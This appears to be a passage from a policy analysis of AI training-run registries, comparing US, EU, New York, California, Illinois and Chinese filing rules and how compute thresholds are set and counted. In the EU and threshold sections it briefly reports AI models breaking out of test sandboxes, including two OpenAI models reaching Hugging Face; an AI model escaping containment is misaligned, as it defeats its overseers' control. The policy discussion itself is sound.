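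Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID might help them distinguish drones with a known operator from unregistered ones flown for a criminal purpose. How well this works depends on how many harmless operators comply. Suppose that a small share *p* of drones are hostile and never broadcast, and that a share *c* of the rest do. If an officer sees a drone and receives no signal, the chance that it is hostile is approximately

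*p* ÷ (1 − *c*)

A silent drone is only about twice as likely to be hostile as a drone picked at random when half of harmless drones broadcast, but about twenty times as likely when 95% do. Hadfield and colleagues expected an AI registry to make developers that avoided it stand out. That likewise requires nearly all other developers to register.

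## AI registration and notification duties in law today

No major jurisdiction currently requires AI developers by law to register each training run. Existing laws apply to companies, models or public-facing services, and a developer can comply with most of them without disclosing how many large runs it has done. The United States came closest to a registry of runs with a scheme that began in 2023, but a new president cancelled it in January 2025 before its main rule took effect.

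### The American reporting rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing the most powerful AI models or intended to. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from theft and sabotage, who held the model weights, and how the models performed in safety tests.

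The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had started to compel such reports, and in September the department proposed a permanent two-stage procedure. A company would first send a short notice each quarter if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the size threshold, or planned to do either within six months. The proposal counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training too. Commerce would then send questions about security, ownership of the weights and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

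After filing once, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters. Officials could then have distinguished a company with nothing to report from one that had failed to file. The FAA could not make that distinction for aircraft owners who sent it nothing for years.

Each notice was due 15 days after the quarter ended. A company that decided in May to start a five-week run on 1 June would have finished it in the first week of July, before its notice was due on 15 July. Most runs of this size take longer to plan, so they would have appeared in an earlier notice. Commerce expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

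President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finalized the rule. The scheme had needed no new statute, so a president could create or end it quickly.

### The European Union: notice of a model

The EU's AI Act has the only notification duty in force that depends directly on training compute. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are often built into other companies' products. Article 51 classifies such a model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do once the model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also decide to put a model trained with less compute in this class.

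The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must then notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure, requires this within two weeks of when the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks can therefore start before the model meets the condition, since developers reserve chips and data long before a large run and normally know in advance roughly how much compute it will take.

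Even a developer that failed to foresee passing 10^25 FLOP would have to file during the run. A run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP that lasts five weeks at a steady speed passes that threshold on about the tenth day, so the two-week filing deadline falls on about the twenty-fourth. The EU rule applies to models, but its timing is stricter than that of the American proposal to register runs.

The notice must include the information needed to show that the model has met the condition, which in practice means an estimate of compute. Article 52 does not require the run's location, dates or hardware. The Act does require providers to record training compute, training time and energy use in the model's technical documentation, but they keep this documentation themselves and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

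A provider doesn't have to wait for an answer after notifying the Commission, so notification is not a licence. The provider may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class, and the provider has to test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The notice identifies who has the heavier duties, much as the Top-Screen did for chemical sites.

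The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to register those systems in an EU database, which is separate from the notification procedure for large models. In July 2026, the EU adopted amendments that postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the notification procedure unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

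### Models that nobody releases

The European duty is much less clear when a company never intends to release its model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and it defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, argues that these definitions leave the legal status of unreleased models unclear. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, also suggests that the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

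The Commission could reply that providers must give notice as soon as they know a model will pass the threshold, and that this duty would make little sense if it began only at release. That argument is strong for a model intended for the market, but weaker for one that a company trains solely to help its own researchers, the case that worried Charnock and colleagues.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. Officials could have already known from a registry entry that the models existed, though the entry would not have prevented the intrusion.

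### What the Commission can do, and what it has published

Providers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, obtain access to them and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for giving it incorrect or misleading information. A Commission spokesman told reporters in September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

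The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. They went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that the Commission did not publish the full list of recipients.

The same reluctance to disclose information makes it hard to judge the notification system itself. Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Neither this list nor a count of the notices providers have sent seems to be public yet. When journalists asked in September which versions of the models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to comment. DeVito and Goldacre could measure compliance with the clinical trial law because anyone can download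 the data from ClinicalTrials.gov, but nobody outside the Commission can yet measure compliance with the AI notification duty.

If nobody has notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk, the Commission can still designate it as such after becoming aware of it. The scientific panel that advises the AI Office can also alert the Office to such a model. Both routes depend on someone learning about the model other than through notification.

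### New York: a register of companies

New York will soon have what looks like the first American AI registry. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version was signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. Section 1428 bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the cost of oversight (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

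Whether a developer has to file depends on its training compute and revenue. The bill text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Accredited universities in the state are exempt for academic research.

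The revenue test leaves a gap because a laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no product to sell could carry out a run above 10^26 operations without having to file. It would still have to report serious safety incidents, because that duty covers frontier developers of any size, but the state might not know to expect reports from it.

The statute lists what the disclosure statement must contain:

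| Item | What the developer must give |
|---|---|
| Names | Its identity and every name under which it does business |
| Offices | Its principal place of business and each office in New York |
| Owners, if the developer or its ultimate parent is private | Everyone with a stake of 5% or more, and everyone who held such a stake in the past five years |
| Owners, if it or its ultimate parent is publicly traded | Everyone with a stake of 50% or more |
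| Contacts | Three people, the first of whom answers official inquiries |

For private companies, the ownership rules require much more than the FAA collects about aircraft. Companies must name their beneficial owners, so an owner should not be able to hide just by using a trust or shell company, although one determined to lie could still stay hidden. Public companies have much less to disclose, because few have a shareholder with half the stock. A private developer that went public could drop most of its investors from its next statement.

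None of the listed items concerns a training run. The developer does not have to disclose how many runs it has carried out, how much compute they used, where the chips were or what its models are called. A reader of the state's list could infer that each company on it had at least started a run above 10^26 operations, since that is a condition of being listed, but not when the run took place or how many others followed.

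Renewal does not fill this gap. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes or there is a material change to what it reported. A new run doesn't change any name, address or shareholding, so it doesn't trigger an update. In two years, a developer could carry out 20 five-week runs in succession and comply with section 1428 without reporting any of them.

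Section 1428 creates a registration requirement, not a licence, although it is worded as a ban. It does not let the state reject a complete statement because officials think a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus the assessments owed. A full year without a statement would therefore cost $365,000 plus assessments.

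If a large developer fails to transmit a document that the Act requires, the state attorney general can separately sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement seems to count as such a document, so a developer that fails to send one may face both this penalty and the daily one.

The Act avoids one of the FAA's mistakes by making registered developers pay the full cost of administering it, including indirect costs. New York's charges rise with its spending, unlike the FAA's $5 fee. Developers may object if the charges grow quickly, since only a handful of them share the cost.

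### What the portal and the rest of the Act add

The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, runs the registry. It opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Neither EconoTimes nor Chip Dispatch mentions any question in the portal about training runs or compute. Chip Dispatch reports that a state spokesperson would not specify what happens to a company that fails to register.

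DIGIT might be able to turn New York's list of companies into a registry of training runs by adding fields to a form, because section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" and another section allows rulemaking. But a developer could argue in court that "all the information" means more of the same kind, such as further names and addresses, and that lawmakers who wanted reports on training would have listed them in the statute. A short amendment would be safer, since the FAA lost its drone registry for seven months in a similar dispute.

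The state's other filings cover models but not their training runs. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are confidential, and officials could learn from them about a powerful model that the public has never seen. Before or when it releases a model, a developer must also publish a transparency report with the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and, for a large developer, the results of its risk assessments. The report does not have to include training compute, even though the law applies to the developer because of the compute it uses.

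Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. DIGIT must keep the public list of registered developers but may not publish their contact details. From January 2028, it must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and any changes to the Act it recommends.

All this will be a lot of work for a new office. WRFA-LP's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that DIGIT got its first full-time employee, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, in September 2026, though other Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the Act. In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act and was still hiring for it. Such a team can easily check a few names and addresses, but it would need quite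 different skills to check a developer's account of a training run.

### California and Illinois: reports without a register

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is largely the same as the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require the same safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. California also uses the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, compared with three in New York, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Large developers send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

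SB 53 has no equivalent of section 1428. California learns who its frontier developers are from what they publish and report, so it has no list that would reveal a company that publishes nothing. The gap is probably small for now, because the largest developers are well known and many have their headquarters in the state.

The California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which set the law's scope. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could verify this. A registry of training runs would also need criteria that companies can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

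Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and adds independent audits. 虎嗅网 notes that Illinois lists development among the activities that bring a company under its law, while SB 53 adds the compute of later retraining to that of the original run. The definitions therefore take training into account, but the main disclosures under the state laws still come at deployment. Regulators learn about earlier stages mostly from internal risk assessments and, in Illinois, from the auditors, who may well see the record of a training run without the state holding it.

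### China: filing before a public launch

China has required AI filings for longer than any other country and probably has the largest register. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. They give their name, the type of algorithm, what it does and an assessment of its safety, and they must display their filing number on their website or app. A company that gives false information to obtain a filing can lose the filing and, in serious cases, be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

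Rules in force since August 2023 extended the system to generative AI services with the same kind of influence. The developer must complete a security assessment, and in practice officials test the model and review its documents before they accept the filing and the public can use it. Although the process is called "filing" in Chinese, it is a licence by the test used for American pesticides, because the government judges the product first. The regulator announced that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

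The Chinese rules have no compute threshold. They apply to generative AI services offered to the public in China, and exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering such services. A small public chatbot may therefore need a filing, while the country's largest training run does not if its owner keeps the model in-house. The rules suit a government mainly concerned with what the public reads, but are of little help in finding out who is training the most powerful models.

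### Bills, pre-emption and a second RAISE Act

The United States has only proposals at federal level, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, and the MONITOR Act. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress could also pre-empt the state laws, meaning override them with a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so New York's registry is still set to go ahead unless Congress or a judge intervenes.

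Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT may let developers report incidents under a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, provided they send New York a copy. This option does not cover the disclosure statement. If Congress pre-empted section 1428 without replacing it, the country would lose its only list of frontier developers required by law. Something similar happened in 2023, when the federal government stopped collecting new Top-Screens.

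New York, by contrast, may expand its RAISE Act. In September, before the Act had taken effect, Governor Hochul said she would look for ways to build on it. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version that would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and possibly limit the computing resources AI companies use.

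Officials could not enforce the last of these ideas, a limit on compute, without knowing how much compute a developer has used. The state does not currently collect that figure, which is absent from its disclosure statement. If New York adopts a limit, it will have to create something close to a registry of training runs, or of the clusters used for them, at the same time.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who files | What they file, and when | What the filing concerns |
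|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and proposed Commerce rule | Order revoked in January 2025; rule never final | US companies with runs above 10^26 operations or very large clusters | Notice each quarter, covering plans for the next six months; then answers on security, weights and tests | Run and cluster |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Evidence that the model meets or will meet the threshold, within two weeks | Model |
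| New York RAISE Act, section 1428 | In force from 1 January 2027; portal open | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Names, offices, owners and contacts, before operating in the state and at least every two years | Company |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | No registration; reports at release, after incidents and on internal risks | Model and incident |
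| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, plus independent audits | Model, incident and company practice |
| China, algorithm filing | In force since March 2022 | Public services that can influence opinion | Algorithm type, use and self-assessment, within ten working days of launch | Algorithm and service |
| China, generative AI filing | In force since August 2023 | Public generative AI services that can influence opinion | Security assessment and supporting documents, in practice before launch | Model and service |

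## Deciding which training runs must be registered, and when

The European, New York and Californian laws all rely on a compute threshold, and a registry of training runs would probably start with one too. A developer can work out how much compute a run will take before it begins, and nobody has to predict what the model will be able to do. But companies and officials disagree about where to set the threshold, and which runs reach it also depends on what a developer must count towards it.

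### Two ways to count

The rule of thumb given earlier multiplies a model's weights by its training tokens and then by six. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models only the active weights count. A model with 200 billion active weights and 20 trillion training tokens takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer can also calculate the total from its hardware:

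training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that goes into the training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for each other. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, does 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation and would train the model above in about seven days.

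How soon a run passes a threshold depends on the size of the cluster. With the same chips and the same utilisation, the times are:

| Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 50,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 200,000 | 17 hours | 7 days |

A hardware count also depends on the number format the chips use. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the user Vladimir Nesov wrote that chips usually work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast. An operation counts as one FLOP in either format, so someone who knows the chips and the dates but assumes the wrong format could get the total wrong by a factor of two to four.

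### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

The higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, became prominent through SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. Ball and Ramakrishnan write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that no research had shown models above this threshold to be especially likely to be dangerous. Supporters chose it as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4. McKernon and colleagues (2024) similarly recommended a threshold above every model then in use but low enough to include the next generation.

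This reasoning depended on the assumption that better models would need much more training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. It had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold.

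Better evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that some took considerably less, and that the models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to backslashN.

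Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably exceptions that took more than 10^26 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also put the largest runs of 2025 above 10^26 FLOP, according to a summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A registry with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have listed some of the strongest models of 2026 and missed others.

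The disclosure also showed how little outsiders know. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks several of them took less than a third of that. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside.

McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face intrusion outside regulation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different explanation. California requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and its law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Both may be correct, but if KQED is right, lowering the threshold alone would not have made the incident reportable.

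California reviewed its rules after dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during and after training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote both registry proposals described earlier, was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations.

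Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden start-ups. When a draft federal bill written by Anthropic began to circulate in October, he warned in a post that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He added in November that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that the costs could favour better-funded laboratories (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

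Sacks is right about a threshold based only on compute. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours on the hardware above. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, it would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $139 million.

However, a law can apply the lower threshold only to large developers. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes duties only for developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the draft bill represents the framework's proposals. A start-up with one $14 million run would have no duties under that test. Sacks's "eventually" still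 partly applies, because fixed dollar amounts will cover more companies as the industry grows.

The case for exempting small companies also depends on what they would have to do. Anthropic's draft bill provides for outside evaluators and lets the government block some releases, whereas a registration notice could be a page long. A registry could ask for that page from every developer whose training run exceeds 10^25 FLOP and reserve heavier duties for large developers, much as the chemical security programme CFATS did with its Top-Screen. One drawback is that including small developers would hurt the registry's compliance record, since small sponsors of clinical trials had the worst compliance. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that covering many developers could distract a regulator with few technical staff from the most serious risks.

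No fixed compute threshold will remain right for long. Cheaper chips bring more developers above it, while better algorithms let strong models stay below it. Nesov estimates that training improvements in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third. A model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of the year would then take 10^26, and another improvement of the same size would bring it to about 3 × 10^25. To deal with falling chip prices, lawmakers added a second condition to SB 1047, a training cost of at least $100 million. That condition would have made the problem with algorithms worse, because more efficient training also costs less.

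### What counts towards the total

Post-training accounts for a larger share of training compute than it did when lawmakers first discussed these thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining, the long first phase, then used about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to grow. At 20%, a developer that counted only pretraining would report 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 10^26. New York's law and the abandoned federal proposal both avoid this undercount by including later phases.

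Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to calculate. The model first attempts many tasks, which takes about two FLOP per active weight for each token it produces. The software then scores the attempts and trains the model on some of them, which takes about six FLOP per active weight per token. If a model with 100 billion active weights produces 10 trillion tokens and is trained on 2 trillion of them, the attempts take 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the training takes 1.2 × 10^24. A developer that applied the usual formula only to the tokens used for training would leave out more than half the compute.

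The omission can be much larger in distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of a large model's output takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below either threshold. If the large model has a trillion active weights, generating those tokens takes another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The small model's run therefore passes 10^25 FLOP only if the law counts the compute used to generate the data.

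Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about synthetic data in general, meaning training data that a model has produced. A reasonable rule would count the compute used to generate any data that the developer makes mainly for a particular run. It should probably not count ordinary web text written by another company's chatbot, because the developer cannot know how much compute produced it. Distillation from a rival's model is harder to handle, since the developer buys the output without knowing how many weights the model used to produce it. The notice could name the rival's model, and the law could require the run to be registered whenever that model is on the register.

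Training also involves a lot of wasted work. Runs often crash, and the developer restarts them from a saved copy of the weights. If the 50,000-chip cluster loses two days of progress, it has to repeat about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should count that work twice, and whether it should count an experimental technique that did nothing for the model. Counting everything is simpler, because nobody has to decide which operations were useful, and the total matches the chips and hours the developer used. A few developers would have to file only because of wasted work, but that does little harm if filing is easy. Developers should also register abandoned runs above the threshold, because they may come back to the weights later.

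One company can also continue training another's model. If one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second firm adds 3 × 10^24, neither run reaches 10^25 but the finished model does. To cover such cases, the count has to include the compute used by earlier developers. The law also needs a second, smaller threshold for added compute, perhaps a tenth of the main one. Otherwise, a hobbyist who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a large open model would have to register. With a main threshold of 10^25, the smaller one would be 10^24, so the second firm would have to register but the hobbyist would not. When developers deliberately split a run to avoid the threshold, the main difficulty is detecting it.

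The same approach would work when a developer merges the results of several parallel runs into one model, since the runs' totals can be added. It also helps with models that keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that counting all the compute used to run such a model would make the threshold almost meaningless. A law could instead count only the computation that changes the weights.

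Their hardest case is a model that helps to design its successor. A company might use a registered model to discover a much more efficient training method, then use that method to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. The earlier model's compute and the company's researchers both contributed to the result, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them in FLOP. McCandlish expects AI to take over more of this algorithmic research, so such runs will probably become more common.

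Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all these questions have answers, but object that the answers must be detailed, will need frequent revision and may differ between states, so that one state's law covers a model that another's does not. They also expect companies to exploit the details, which would force regulators into burdensome audits. This argument is stronger against attaching heavy duties to a threshold than against a registry, because a company gains little by manipulating its count to avoid a one-page notice, unless it wants to hide the run.

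### Triggers other than compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies instead of models. It would apply to developers that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on compute. They estimate that five to ten American companies train frontier models. Anthropic once proposed a purely financial test too, with cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

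Improvements in algorithms do little to weaken a financial test, and a company can apply it without counting FLOP. But it would miss runs by newcomers, universities and government laboratories. At the assumed $4 per chip-hour, a company could rent enough hardware for six runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year for about $830 million, and it would stay below the $1 billion limit if it spent little on anything else. A test based only on revenue, like New York's, would miss even more runs. A financial test also determines only who must file. Large companies run thousands of computations that change some model's weights, so a registry must still specify which of these must be registered.

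Capability tests would measure the danger more directly, and Anthropic's framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train. But a developer cannot test a model before training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties would probably first appear during training, when they are also hardest to measure. A registry that relied on capability tests would miss abandoned runs and models whose dangerous capabilities testers failed to find.

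Registration could also depend on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use loss and other measurements to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Developers can forecast loss fairly well before a run, and a loss threshold would still cover an efficient run that uses less compute. However, loss would have been a poor way to identify o1 because, as Kaplan notes, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

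A government could also register computing clusters. The federal proposal of 2024 set its reporting threshold at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of the 50,000-chip cluster above. A 5,000-chip cluster would fall below that threshold, yet it can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. The threshold would also miss a run spread over several smaller sites, and would include clusters used only to answer customers' questions. California's SB 1047 would instead have required cluster operators to assess any customer that bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

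| Trigger | When a developer can tell | Runs it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Efficient runs, and distilled models if the law ignores the cost of their data |
| Revenue or research spending | Once a year | Runs by newcomers, universities and government laboratories |
| Capability tests | During or after the run | Abandoned runs, and models that testers underestimate |
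| Pretraining loss | Roughly before the run, exactly during it | Runs that gain most from reinforcement learning |
| Cluster size | When it builds or rents the cluster | Long runs on small clusters, and runs spread over several |

All these triggers apply before customers start using the model, but its performance also depends on how much computing power it uses to answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier laws rested on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce better models, while companies were turning to longer reasoning instead. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits. That claim now looks weaker, because charts published by Kaplan show pretraining loss still falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the warning about reasoning still applies, because a company can improve a model's answers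 by letting it reason for longer, without any new run to register.

Compute is still the best main trigger for a registry of runs because it is the only one that identifies a particular run in advance with reasonable precision. Its main weakness is that it can miss an unusually efficient developer whose runs all fall below the threshold. To cover this gap, a registry could use a financial test to identify large developers and require them to register their largest run of the year, whatever its size, as well as every run above 10^25 FLOP.

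### Before the run, during it or before use

If a developer must file within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, a fast cluster can finish a run before the notice is due. The 50,000-chip cluster passes that threshold on the third day, so the notice is due on about the seventeenth, ten days after the run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have ended. During those two weeks, the cluster can do a further 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the notice would be due on about the forty-third day, when a run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP would already have finished.

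The EU's two-week period can start before a planned run begins, but to enforce it, officials would have to find out what the company knew and when. A deadline set a fixed time before the run starts is easier to enforce, and a notice due two weeks before a large run should rarely delay it.

Filing beforehand makes entries less accurate, because a developer may cancel a run, shrink it, or extend it when early results look good. Entries for cancelled runs can expire, as filings do for satellites that nobody launches. Runs that grow unexpectedly need a separate deadline, which should be only days long because the 50,000-chip cluster could perform another 10^25 FLOP in three days.

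McKernon and colleagues proposed requiring registration just before deployment. This deadline gives the fullest entry but leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Moving the deadline to the first internal use would cover those models, but that moment is hard to identify because engineers try out half-trained models throughout a run. An engineer may use one for help with code weeks before anyone decides it is ready for the rest of the company.

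Registration could happen in two steps. The developer would file a short notice before the run, then add the final compute when training ends or before anyone outside the training team uses the model, whichever comes first. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic now continue pretraining models they have already released. If so, a run may have no clear end. Requiring an update each time the total compute doubles would deal with this and add little work, since a model whose training compute grew from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP over several years would need only six updates.

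## Deciding what each record must contain

Two detailed lists of what to record already exist. McKernon and colleagues drew up one in 2024 for their registry of models, and the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* sets out the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep. Both mostly describe a finished model, so a registry of runs needs some fields that neither contains. Each extra field adds work and gives spies more to steal, so it should have a definite user and preferably someone who can check it.

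### The developer and the model's ancestry

The entry starts with the legal entity that carries out the run, its parent company and main owners, and one responsible officer. Officials need these details to send questions or penalties, and to reach someone who can stop the computation in an emergency. McKernon and colleagues require the company's name, registration number, legal form, address and emergency contact, but make its owners and parent company optional. The American aircraft register reveals little about who controls a plane, and an AI registry should avoid this problem by making ownership details compulsory. New York's disclosure statement already covers owners, so a registry there could reuse it.

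Officials can check a company register in minutes to confirm that an entity exists. Establishing who really controls it is harder. Contact details go out of date when people change jobs, but an official can test an emergency number by calling it.

The registry office then gives the run a number, which the developer repeats in incident reports, chip rental contracts and entries for later runs. The developer also lists the earlier models whose weights or output the run uses. If investigators find a hidden flaw in one model, they can use these lists to find others that may have inherited it.

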